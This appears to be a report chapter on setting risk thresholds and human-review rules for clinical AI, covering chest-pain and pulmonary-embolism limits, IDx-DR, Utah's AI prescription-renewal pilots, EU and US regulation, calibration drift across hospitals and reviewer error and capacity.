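In *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event…?*, Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013) surveyed emergency clinicians about patients they send home with chest pain. Researchers usually cite the survey for a limit of about 1% on the risk of such an event within 30 days. The American College of Emergency Physicians was slightly more lenient in its 2018 chest pain policy, where it assumed that most patients and doctors would accept 1% to 2%.

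Whether a hospital meets such a limit depends on what it counts. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 2.2% of the 926 patients whom doctors sent home had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The HEART score adds up points for the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and troponin. If doctors had instead discharged the 524 patients with a low score, the rate would have been 5.2%. For deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures to restore blood flow alone, the rates were 0.5% and 1.5%. The doctors' decisions would therefore meet a 1% limit only under the narrower count.

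A regulator who caps errors has to specify which events count and for how long, or a hospital can meet the cap by changing the definition. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* found 25 cardiac events within 30 days of 12,853 visits that ended in discharge after a short observation, or 0.20%. Seven were heart attacks of the type that shows most clearly on an ECG. All seven patients came back 3 to 29 days later with new ECG changes, so the disease had probably progressed after they left.

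### The 2% testing threshold for pulmonary embolism

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors who suspect one often start with D-dimer, a blood test that is frequently positive in people without a clot. If the result is positive, they follow it with a CT scan. According to *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, patients whose probability of an embolism is below 1.8% should not have the blood test, because a positive result would lead to a scan that does more harm than good on average.

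Researchers calculated this figure with Pauker and Kassirer's method. When the test itself can do harm, the formula for the testing threshold becomes

testing threshold = [harm of test + (1 − specificity) × harm of treatment] ÷ [(1 − specificity) × harm of treatment + sensitivity × benefit of treatment].

The following invented figures give a threshold near 2%. Suppose treatment saves 20 of every 100 patients with a clot and kills 2 of every 100 without one. Testing kills 2 of every 1,000 patients, detects 90% of clots and clears 95% of patients without one. The threshold is then 0.003 ÷ 0.181, or about 1.7%.

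| Probability of a clot | Clots among 1,000 patients | Deaths prevented by testing them all | Deaths caused by testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 1.7% | 17 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 50 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

The threshold that doctors apply as a fixed rule therefore comes from a one-time calculation of harms, and it should change when those harms do. If testing became half as dangerous, the threshold in this example would fall to 1.1%.

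In 2004, Jeffrey Kline and colleagues developed a checklist, PERC, to identify patients who need no test for pulmonary embolism. The patient must be under 50, with a pulse below 100, blood oxygen above 94%, no one-sided leg swelling, no coughing of blood, no recent injury or surgery, no earlier clot and no oestrogen treatment. Doctors use PERC only when they already think an embolism is unlikely. Of the patients in the original study who met all eight criteria, 1.4% had an embolism, but the 95% interval reached about 3%, so the study could not show that the true rate was below 1.8%.

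A French trial, PROPER, provided stronger evidence in 2018. Among its 1,916 low-risk patients, 13% of the PERC group had a scan, compared with 23% of the other group. Doctors missed one embolism in the PERC group and none in the other. The threshold seems to have remained largely unchanged. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, a 2024 review, still advises against testing patients who meet all the criteria, on the grounds that the risks of testing outweigh the risk of an embolism.

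### Cases that always go to a person

A doctor can use PERC without calculating a probability for the patient. A hospital can write similar rules for an AI system by listing symptoms, drugs or patient groups that always require human review. The program checks the list before the confidence score, so even a score of 99.9% cannot override it. The score doesn't have to be calibrated for the rules to work.

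Utah has used such rules in pilots that let AI systems renew prescriptions. One company, Legion Health, has a system that renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health's system to pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a person. The system may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives).

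Another company, Doctronic, may renew prescriptions for some drugs that prevent blood clots. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed questions for patients taking them. The system would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine or stool, coughing up blood, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers that raise the risk of bleeding, and recent or planned surgery. A single "yes" would send the request to a doctor. Patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days, even if they answered "no" to every question.

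A hospital doesn't need labelled cases to work out how much extra work a rule creates. Suppose the chest-pain department decides that everyone who has fainted must see a doctor, and its records show that 50 of the 600 patients it would send home have fainted. Coverage falls from 60% to 55%. If one of the three missed heart attacks is among those 50, selective error falls from 0.5% to 0.36%, but the department needs diagnoses to find that out.

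Red-flag rules also depend on someone noticing the red flag. A patient may not mention fainting, or a chatbot may not ask about it. A longer list of red flags catches more dangerous cases, but a list of every symptom a heart attack can cause would send nearly everyone to a doctor.

### IDx-DR and its preset floors

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device to use AI to detect diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. IDx-DR either refers the patient to an eye specialist or gives a negative result and advises the patient to come back in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

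Before the trial, which included about 900 adults with diabetes, the developers required sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. Chief Healthcare Executive's *The Numbers Behind the First FDA-Approved Autonomous AI Diagnostic System* reports 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, with usable images from 96% of patients. However, the published 95% interval for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, includes the 85% minimum, so the result would have been undecided under Epstein's rule for AusClinBench.

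A minimum sensitivity limits the share of diseased patients whom the device misses, but it does not limit the risk that a patient with a negative result has the disease, because that risk also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have the disease. At 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, IDx-DR would miss 26 of them and correctly clear 720 healthy people, so 3.5% of its negative results would be wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 had the disease, 0.8% of negative results would be wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity.

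These floors applied to one trial. The FDA created a new category for devices of this kind, and its later file on the 2022 version, *IDx-DR v2.3*, gives the rules. Developers must test sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative answers, but the rules set no minimum for any of them. A later device could therefore have lower floors if the FDA accepted the reasons for them.

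### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with Doctronic relies more on doctors' review than on numerical limits. The company signed Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, and the service was live by January 2026. Its system may renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

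The system first checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the old prescription and a national record of dispensed drugs. If that record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the system sends the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It must escalate if the answers conflict, suggest a complication from the drug or make the case too complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time.

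The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

If doctors found no errors in the first 250 cases, the 3/*n* bound would put the error rate below about 1.2%. After 1,000 more without an error, the bound would be about 0.3%. But the agreement sets no maximum number of errors. It requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the system but sets no pass mark, and it gives no figures for the "predetermined safety thresholds" for escalation.

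To pass Legion's pilot, the system needs doctors to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. Even so, four disagreements in 250 cases would show only that the true disagreement rate is below about 3.6%, and nine in 1,000 would show only that it is below about 1.6%.

Doctronic's early results would not meet Legion's standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This figure is higher partly because a second reviewer could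 turn a disagreement into an approval but not the reverse.

The doctors also called 31% of the escalations they reviewed "overly cautious", and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Loosening the rules would probably also let through more of the renewals that doctors question. A numerical limit in the agreement would let the state tell whether the change had gone too far.

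Agreement with doctors is an incomplete test. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently. Reviewing doctors judge each case on the information the system collected, so if it fails to ask about a symptom, they may approve its mistake. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. If doctors disagree with each other in several cases out of 100, that comparison cannot show that the system's error rate is below 1%.

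In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients could otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answer covers only the first phase, but the board's objection applies most strongly to the later ones.

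The state has since tightened the rules. Under the original agreement, the first phase ended after 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to the next phase. Easy allergy renewals therefore can't qualify the system to renew heart drugs. The office also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

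The second phase is less clear. The agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 cases, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10%. If doctors checked only 100 cases and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3% instead of 0.3%.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its original term ended in October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision by the state. Utah is meanwhile expanding the programme. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

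### What EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include emergency triage systems and many medical devices, but it does not require a person to approve every decision. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, ignore or reverse its answers, and stop it.

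It also sets no maximum error rate or minimum confidence. Its only number applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where in most cases at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves developers to state what their system achieves.

Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements were to apply to uses such as triage from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

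In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals and let them check the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images, such as IDx-DR, does not qualify. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, sets no general error limit or confidence threshold.

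The FDA does not always act when an AI program fails to qualify for the exemption. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. For now, a hospital that wants a numerical limit has to take one from a specific authorisation or set its own.

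### When a ceiling causes harm

Decision theorists object that a strict ceiling can hurt the patients it is meant to protect. Suppose a hospital forbids its system to clear anyone with more than a 0.5% risk of pulmonary embolism and sends all of them for testing. Consider 1,000 patients who each have a 1% risk, using the invented figures from earlier.

| | No testing | Testing everyone |
|---|---|---|
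| Missed clots | 10 | 1 |
| Deaths prevented by treatment | 0 | 1.8 |
| Deaths caused by tests and unnecessary treatment | 0 | 3.0 |

The number of missed clots falls by 90%, and patients who test negative have a remaining risk of about 0.1%. An inspector who counted only missed clots would call the ceiling a success, although it caused 1.2 more deaths than it prevented. Hospitals have reason to make this mistake because a missed clot can lead to a lawsuit. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* attributes part of the overtesting in the United States to legal pressure.

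Delay can do similar harm. The Utah office considered allowing Doctronic to renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's medical record or the patient agreed to a video appointment. The office rejected this option in its memorandum, partly because an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It also cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals would have helped only some of them, so the figure is a poor guide to how many lives the pilot could save. But the memorandum is right to count both unsafe renewals and missed doses as harm.

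Supporters of fixed limits can reply that the problem in the embolism example is what the system does with patients above the ceiling. If it referred the 1,000 patients to a doctor instead of ordering tests, a doctor who applied the 1.8% threshold would send most of them home. This would avoid the unnecessary scans, but it would take 1,000 consultations and work only if the doctors had time and judged the cases well.

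A regulator can also limit both kinds of error. IDx-DR had to meet minimum levels of both sensitivity and specificity, so it could not pass by referring everyone to a specialist. For embolism, a hospital could cap both the number of missed clots and the number of scans per clot found, and inspectors could check both.

The decision theorists' calculation also depends on its figures. If testing killed 1 patient in 2,000 instead of 2 in 1,000, it would cause about 1.5 deaths in the example and prevent 1.8, so the strict ceiling would be right. A hospital that recalculated the harms for each patient could use a wrong figure without anyone noticing, whereas outsiders have a chance to find the mistake if the limit is published. The embolism threshold combines the two approaches. Researchers weighed the harms once and published the result, and doctors now apply it as a rule. This works as long as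 someone repeats the calculation when tests or treatments become safer.

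## Whether confidence keeps its meaning with new patients

A published limit, such as the 1.8% threshold for pulmonary embolism, helps only if the probability compared with it is right for the patient. Chow's rule has the same weakness. A hospital's staff can agree on how to weigh errors against escalations, but the confidence usually comes from a model built on other hospitals' patients. People who favour such rules or borrowed thresholds tend to assume that the confidence is still accurate or that a simple correction will fix it, while statisticians who ask for local labels doubt both assumptions.

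### When only the frequency of disease changes

Suppose one in five patients at a specialist hospital has a certain disease. A finding on a scan appears in 90% of the patients with the disease and 2.5% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 180 with the disease and 20 without it have the finding, so a patient with the finding has a 90% probability of disease. At a general clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease, the same finding appears in 18 patients with the disease and about 25 without it per 1,000, so the probability is only 42%.

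Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the correction without a new count:

odds of disease here = odds stated there × (overall odds of disease here ÷ overall odds of disease there).

A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The overall odds are 1 to 4 at the hospital and 1 to 49 at the clinic, so the corrected odds are 9 × 4/49, or 0.73 to 1.

| Probability of disease stated at the hospital | Corrected for the clinic |
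|---|---|
| 99% | 89% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% |

Moving a system from the hospital to the clinic produces false alarms, but the opposite move is more dangerous. If the clinic's system is 99% confident that a patient does not have the disease, the same findings justify only 89% confidence at the hospital, so a threshold meant to tolerate a 1% risk of missing the disease would tolerate a risk of about 11% there.

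The correction requires the frequency of the disease at the new site, which a hospital can sometimes estimate from unlabelled records. The share of patients that a system flags is

share flagged = sensitivity × frequency + (1 − specificity) × (1 − frequency),

which rearranges to

frequency = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a system with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6.5% of the clinic's records, the estimated frequency is 2%. With 10,000 records, chance adds an error of about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. A small change in specificity causes a larger error. If the true frequency is 2% but specificity at the clinic is 94%, the system will flag 7.5% of the records. The clinic will then estimate a frequency of 3.3% and correct a 90% confidence to 55% instead of 42%.

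Both formulas assume that the disease produces the same findings at both sites, and the correction also assumes that confidence was calibrated to begin with. Unlabelled records can sometimes contradict the first assumption. In this example, a flagged share below 5% would imply a negative disease frequency, which is impossible. Unlabelled records cannot confirm the assumption, however, because two hospitals with identical records can have different outcomes.

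### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a US company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, the model flagged 18% of the stays. It caught 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were right. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* later cited these figures as a reason for testing the model in more hospitals.

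The AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. Correcting for how common sepsis is could not have raised it, because that correction doesn't change how patients are ranked. Part of the disagreement was about how to label sepsis cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

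In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each retrained it. The new version outperformed the first at all four, but the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied widely between them.

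| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of them | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and left each health system to choose its own after testing. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan and more at the other three health systems. The score is not a probability, so a hospital would need labels to convert scores into probabilities before it could derive a threshold from the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms.

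The frequency of sepsis does not explain these differences. Correcting Michigan's 13% for the lower frequency at MetroHealth gives about 6%, but the actual figure there was 20%, so the correction would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising infections that patients already have on arrival than sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. Sepsis was producing different findings at different hospitals, although the correction assumes that its findings stay the same.

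The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30.1% of the cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share caught from 60% to about 42%.

### New machines and software updates

In breast screening, a system using old thresholds has flagged more women than a human reader did, even though it still ranked them well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of Google's mammogram-reading system at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024, with thresholds based on data from 2016. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while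 the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new mammograms. A change of equipment was one likely cause of the high recall rates. In the earlier data, the system recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older one.

After about two weeks, the researchers reset the thresholds using recall rates alone, because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. They wanted the system's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, which was 4.7% at both services. The system's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second, so it still missed the target at the second.

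Counting recalls needs no labels, but it cannot show why the rate has changed. If more women have cancer, a system should recall more women, and raising the threshold to bring the rate down would miss some cancers. Cancer was more common in the weeks after the reset. Checking accuracy directly takes far more data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the system with human readers to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers in each group of women, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 screenings. Their silent run included 73 cancers in total.

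Even one screening programme may need several thresholds. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a commercial system to 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in Switzerland. The threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity was 16 for the Philips machine, 30 for the GE machine and 37 for the Siemens machine. At a shared threshold of 23, the system caught only 65.7% of the cancers on the Philips machine, compared with 90.5% on each of the other two. Lowering the threshold to 16 raised the Philips figure to 77.1%, still well below the 94.3% that two radiologists achieved on the same machine. The Philips percentages are rough because that group had only 35 cancers.

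A programme could have noticed the problem without any diagnoses. The median score was 3 on the Philips machine, compared with 8 and 10 on the others, and differences in the women's age and breast density did not explain the gap. But the programme could not have learned from the scores alone that the system would still miss almost a quarter of the cancers after the threshold was changed.

Updating a mammography machine's software can have a similar effect. In an earlier study, *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, the AI system recalled 48.3% of women at a preset threshold and 13.0% after the threshold was adjusted. The recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, although the AI system had not changed. Updates to an AI system can also change its scores. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates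 in breast screening* reports that a new version gave the highest score to more of the cancers found at screening, but not to more of those that appeared between screenings. A hospital that kept its old threshold after such an update would be applying it to a different scale.

### Language models and the default of 50%

A language model that answers "yes" or "no" also has a threshold, even if nobody chose one. It gives whichever answer it considers more likely, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, calculated the underlying score as

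score = probability of "yes" ÷ (probability of "yes" + probability of "no").

When Wienholt and colleagues asked Google's medical model MedGemma-27B whether chest X-rays were normal, it answered "no" for every image. Yet its scores ranked the normal images above the abnormal ones with an AUC of 0.921. With a threshold of 0.5%, chosen on labelled images, it recognised 94.5% of the normal X-rays and 69.6% of the abnormal ones. The best threshold was 7.2% for fluid around the lungs and 89.9% for medical devices such as tubes, so no single replacement for the 50% threshold would have worked. Wienholt and colleagues cite similar results for Jev, a model trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities. On 37 datasets, it ranked cases well, but 50% was often a poor threshold.

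*SUP-MIMIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller shift with a large effect. It tested whether 13 language models could tell from intensive-care records if a patient had a particular disease. At the default threshold of 50%, every model was biased towards answering "healthy". Lowering the threshold to between 43% and 48% raised the detection rate among sick patients by 10 to 15 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate rose from 52% to 65%, so about 13% of the sick patients must have had scores just under 50%.

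A hospital should not copy those thresholds. Yu and colleagues used labels to find the threshold at which sick and healthy patients were equally likely to get a wrong answer, which ignores that a missed disease may be worse than a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold for calibrated scores is about 9%. The benchmark's disease frequency is also artificial. One task pairs each sick patient with a similar patient who does not have the disease, and another uses only sick patients.

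Confidence can also change its meaning as information comes in during a consultation. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 confidence measures on three sets of cases, giving Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 between 1% and 100% of each patient's information. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with more information, but many measures worked on one set and failed on another. With Llama-3.1, a measure based on the entropy of the model's words separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUC of 0.766 on exam cases, but 0.501, no better than chance, on the synthetic patients of DDXPlus.

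One cause is that models build long medical terms from fragments. In an example from the study, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity". It gave the first fragment, "Ant", a low probability, but the fragments after it were almost certain. The average probability across the fragments was 75%, which mostly reflected how predictable the spelling was.

Asking GPT-4.1 to state its confidence worked better. Its average stated confidence and its accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.98 across the six levels of information on all three sets. A high correlation does not make the confidence usable with a threshold, because a model whose confidence rose from 85% to 95% while its accuracy rose from 10% to 50% could have an equally high one. Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, looks up the symptoms expected for a diagnosis and checks which ones the patient has reported, denied or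 not mentioned. On DDXPlus with Llama-3.1, its AUC was 0.129 higher than the average of the other methods.

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 cases of memory problems caused by either Alzheimer-type decline or depression, and gave each to GPT-4.1-nano in three wordings. The model's confidence fell by about five percentage points when information was missing but hardly changed when the evidence conflicted. A system that uses this confidence to decide when to stop asking questions might therefore ask another when a test result is missing, but commit to a diagnosis when two results point to different diseases.

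When moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline came with signs of depression, GPT-4.1-nano was right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 73%. Those figures come from only nine answers to three cases, and the newer GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on the cases that had a correct answer. But GPT-4.1-nano looked too cautious overall, with 93.5% accuracy and 78.4% average confidence, so someone checking only the overall figures would have had reason to lower the threshold.

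### Averages dominated by easy cases

The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, used US records to predict which babies would die in their first year, as about 0.6% did. Their model used 12 facts known at birth, such as birth weight, and they chose a 5% risk as an illustrative threshold for extra follow-up. For each of 4,000 babies, they calculated a range for the risk and called the decision ambiguous if the range included 5%. They then compared two measures:

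ambiguity overall = ambiguous babies ÷ all babies

ambiguity among possible referrals = ambiguous babies ÷ (ambiguous babies + babies clearly above 5%).

After the model had learned from 141,345 births, 1.3% of all decisions were ambiguous, compared with 57% of possible referrals. Of the 4,000 babies, about 54 were ambiguous, 40 were clearly above the threshold and 3,900 were clearly below it. A rule that stops data collection when few decisions are ambiguous overall would stop there, leaving more than half of the possible referrals unresolved. Even after 300,000 births and 1,660 deaths, 41% of possible referrals were still ambiguous.

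The model looked well calibrated on average across 100,000 births from the following year, mostly because it was right about babies who were unlikely to need follow-up. At the 5% threshold, it flagged only half of the babies who died.

The 0.57 figure is cautious, because an ambiguous decision is not necessarily wrong and because Foo and Chang made their ranges wide enough to hold for all 4,000 babies at 18 successive checks. The ranges can still be too narrow, because they assume the model has the right form. In a simulation where the model left out one curved relationship, every run that reached a stopping point treated at least one wrong decision as settled.

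### What would settle the matter at one hospital

Supporters of cost rules can accept all this and still let a hospital keep its ratio of 100 to 1 when it buys a new scanner, provided that it checks the probabilities again. Supporters of fixed limits can likewise keep a cap on missed heart attacks, but not a cap written as a score, because a score of 25 can mean different things in two hospitals. Agreement between models offers little protection here, because a new scanner can shift all their scores together.

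If new patients differ only in how common the disease is, a hospital can correct every probability with one number, and estimating that number takes fewer labels than setting a new threshold from scratch. A model may also still rank new patients well, as it did in the London screening services, in which case only the threshold needs to be reset.

A hospital can find out whether only the frequency of the disease has changed by running the system silently and diagnosing random samples of patients at two or more levels of confidence. If so, the stated odds will be wrong by the same factor at every level. In the earlier example, about 42% of the patients with a stated probability of 90% would have the disease, and about 7.5% of those at 50%. If 30% of the patients at 50% had it instead, no correction for frequency could fit both results, and the hospital would have to recalibrate the system with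 its own labels. A hundred diagnoses at each level would be enough to tell these two patterns apart.

The separate check on patients just inside the threshold is still necessary. Suppose the chest-pain department follows up 300 patients with a stated risk between 0.5% and 1%, a group that would take about 1,500 arrivals to collect. If their average risk is 0.9%, the chance of finding six or more heart attacks is about 6%. If their average risk is 3%, that chance is almost 90%. Six heart attacks would therefore be a strong reason to make the rule stricter, for example by sending home only patients with a stated risk below 0.5%. Finding none would support keeping the 1% limit until the hospital changes its troponin test, updates the software or starts to see different patients.

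## What happens when thresholds are set too high or too low

A threshold set by Chow's rule may be wrong even if the hospital's confidence scores are accurate, because the rule assumes that reviewers decide every escalated case correctly. If reviewers make mistakes or have too little time, escalating a case may not make anyone safer.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Suppose reviewers get a fixed share of their cases wrong. Then

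expected cost of escalating = cost of an escalation + reviewer's error rate × cost of an error.

The system should commit when this exceeds the expected cost of committing. Dividing by the cost of an error, as before, gives

tolerance = cost of an escalation ÷ cost of an error + reviewer's error rate.

If an error is 100 times as bad as an escalation and the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, the tolerance rises from 1% to 4% and the threshold falls from 99% to 96%. In 1,000 cases at 97% confidence, the system and the reviewer would each get about 30 wrong, so the hospital would do 1,000 reviews without reducing errors. At 95% confidence, the system would get 50 wrong. Review would prevent 20 errors, which are as bad as 2,000 reviews, so reviewing the 1,000 cases is worthwhile.

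The correction also changes what an existing threshold implies. ConfTriage, a system for lung nodules, refers a case to its image-reading network when the chance of error exceeds 22%. If that network is wrong on 15% of the referred nodules, its errors account for 15 of the 22 percentage points, leaving seven for the burden of the referral itself. The threshold then implies that an error is about 14 times as bad as a referral, compared with 4.5 times under Chow's original rule.

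A fixed error rate is often the wrong description of a reviewer, however. It implies that the reviewer turns 3% of the system's correct answers into wrong ones. Among 1,000 chest-pain patients with a 1% risk, only ten have a heart attack, so a doctor can't miss 30. The doctor can also admit someone needlessly, but that does far less harm. A more general formula separates the two kinds of mistake:

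tolerance = (cost ratio + errors added) ÷ (1 − errors missed + errors added).

The cost ratio is the cost of an escalation divided by the cost of an error. "Errors missed" is the share of the system's wrong answers that the reviewer fails to correct, and "errors added" is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong. With a cost ratio of 1%, the formula gives these tolerances.

| Errors missed | Errors added | Tolerance |
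|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 3% | 0% | 1.03% |
| 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 50% | 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 0% | 5% |

A chest-pain department whose doctors miss 3% of heart attacks should keep its tolerance at about 1%. Raising it to 4% would send home many patients whose heart attacks those doctors would have caught. A 4% tolerance suits a task such as choosing among many possible diagnoses, where a reviewer can easily replace a right answer with an equally harmful wrong one.

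The rates should be measured on escalated cases, which are usually harder than average, and this requires labels. A hospital without labels can count how often its doctors overrule the system, but not how often they were right to do so.

### More referrals than reviewers

Suppose a hospital's system handles 1,000 cases a day and its threshold sends 200 of them to doctors, who can review only 50. If the other 150 wait each day, the backlog reaches 1,500 cases after ten days, which is 30 days of work. If the doctors look at all 200, they have two minutes for each review that should take eight, and they will probably miss more errors.

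The hospital could also review only 50 cases and let the system's answer stand for the rest. Suppose 50 of the 200 have a 10% chance of error, 50 have 5% and 100 have 2%, and the doctors correct every error they see.

| Cases reviewed | Errors prevented per day | Errors remaining among the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The first 50 to arrive | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| The 50 with the highest risk | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| All 200 | 9.5 | 0 |

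Reviewing the riskiest cases first prevents about twice as many errors as reviewing them in order of arrival, and it requires only a good ranking of cases by risk. But it leaves cases with a 5% chance of error unreviewed, so the hospital in practice accepts a risk of at least 5%, even if its policy sets a limit of 1%. The patients whose cases go unreviewed face this extra risk, and they may believe that a doctor has checked their case.

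Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it gives every escalation the same cost. When all the slots are full, each new review displaces another, so the cost of an escalation includes the errors in the displaced case. The hospital can use the same reasoning to decide whether to hire. Each of the next 50 slots would prevent 0.05 errors on average. If an error is as bad as 100 reviews, a slot is worth adding as long as it costs no more than five times the assumed cost of a review.

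If the average number of referrals matches the 50 slots available each day, the hospital would still receive more than 50 on nearly half of all days. A threshold that sends 40 cases a day on average would reduce this to about one day in 20, provided that cases arrive independently. The hospital can find such a threshold from its unlabelled records.

### Reviewers who follow the system or ignore it

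Reviewers often see the system's answer before forming their own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

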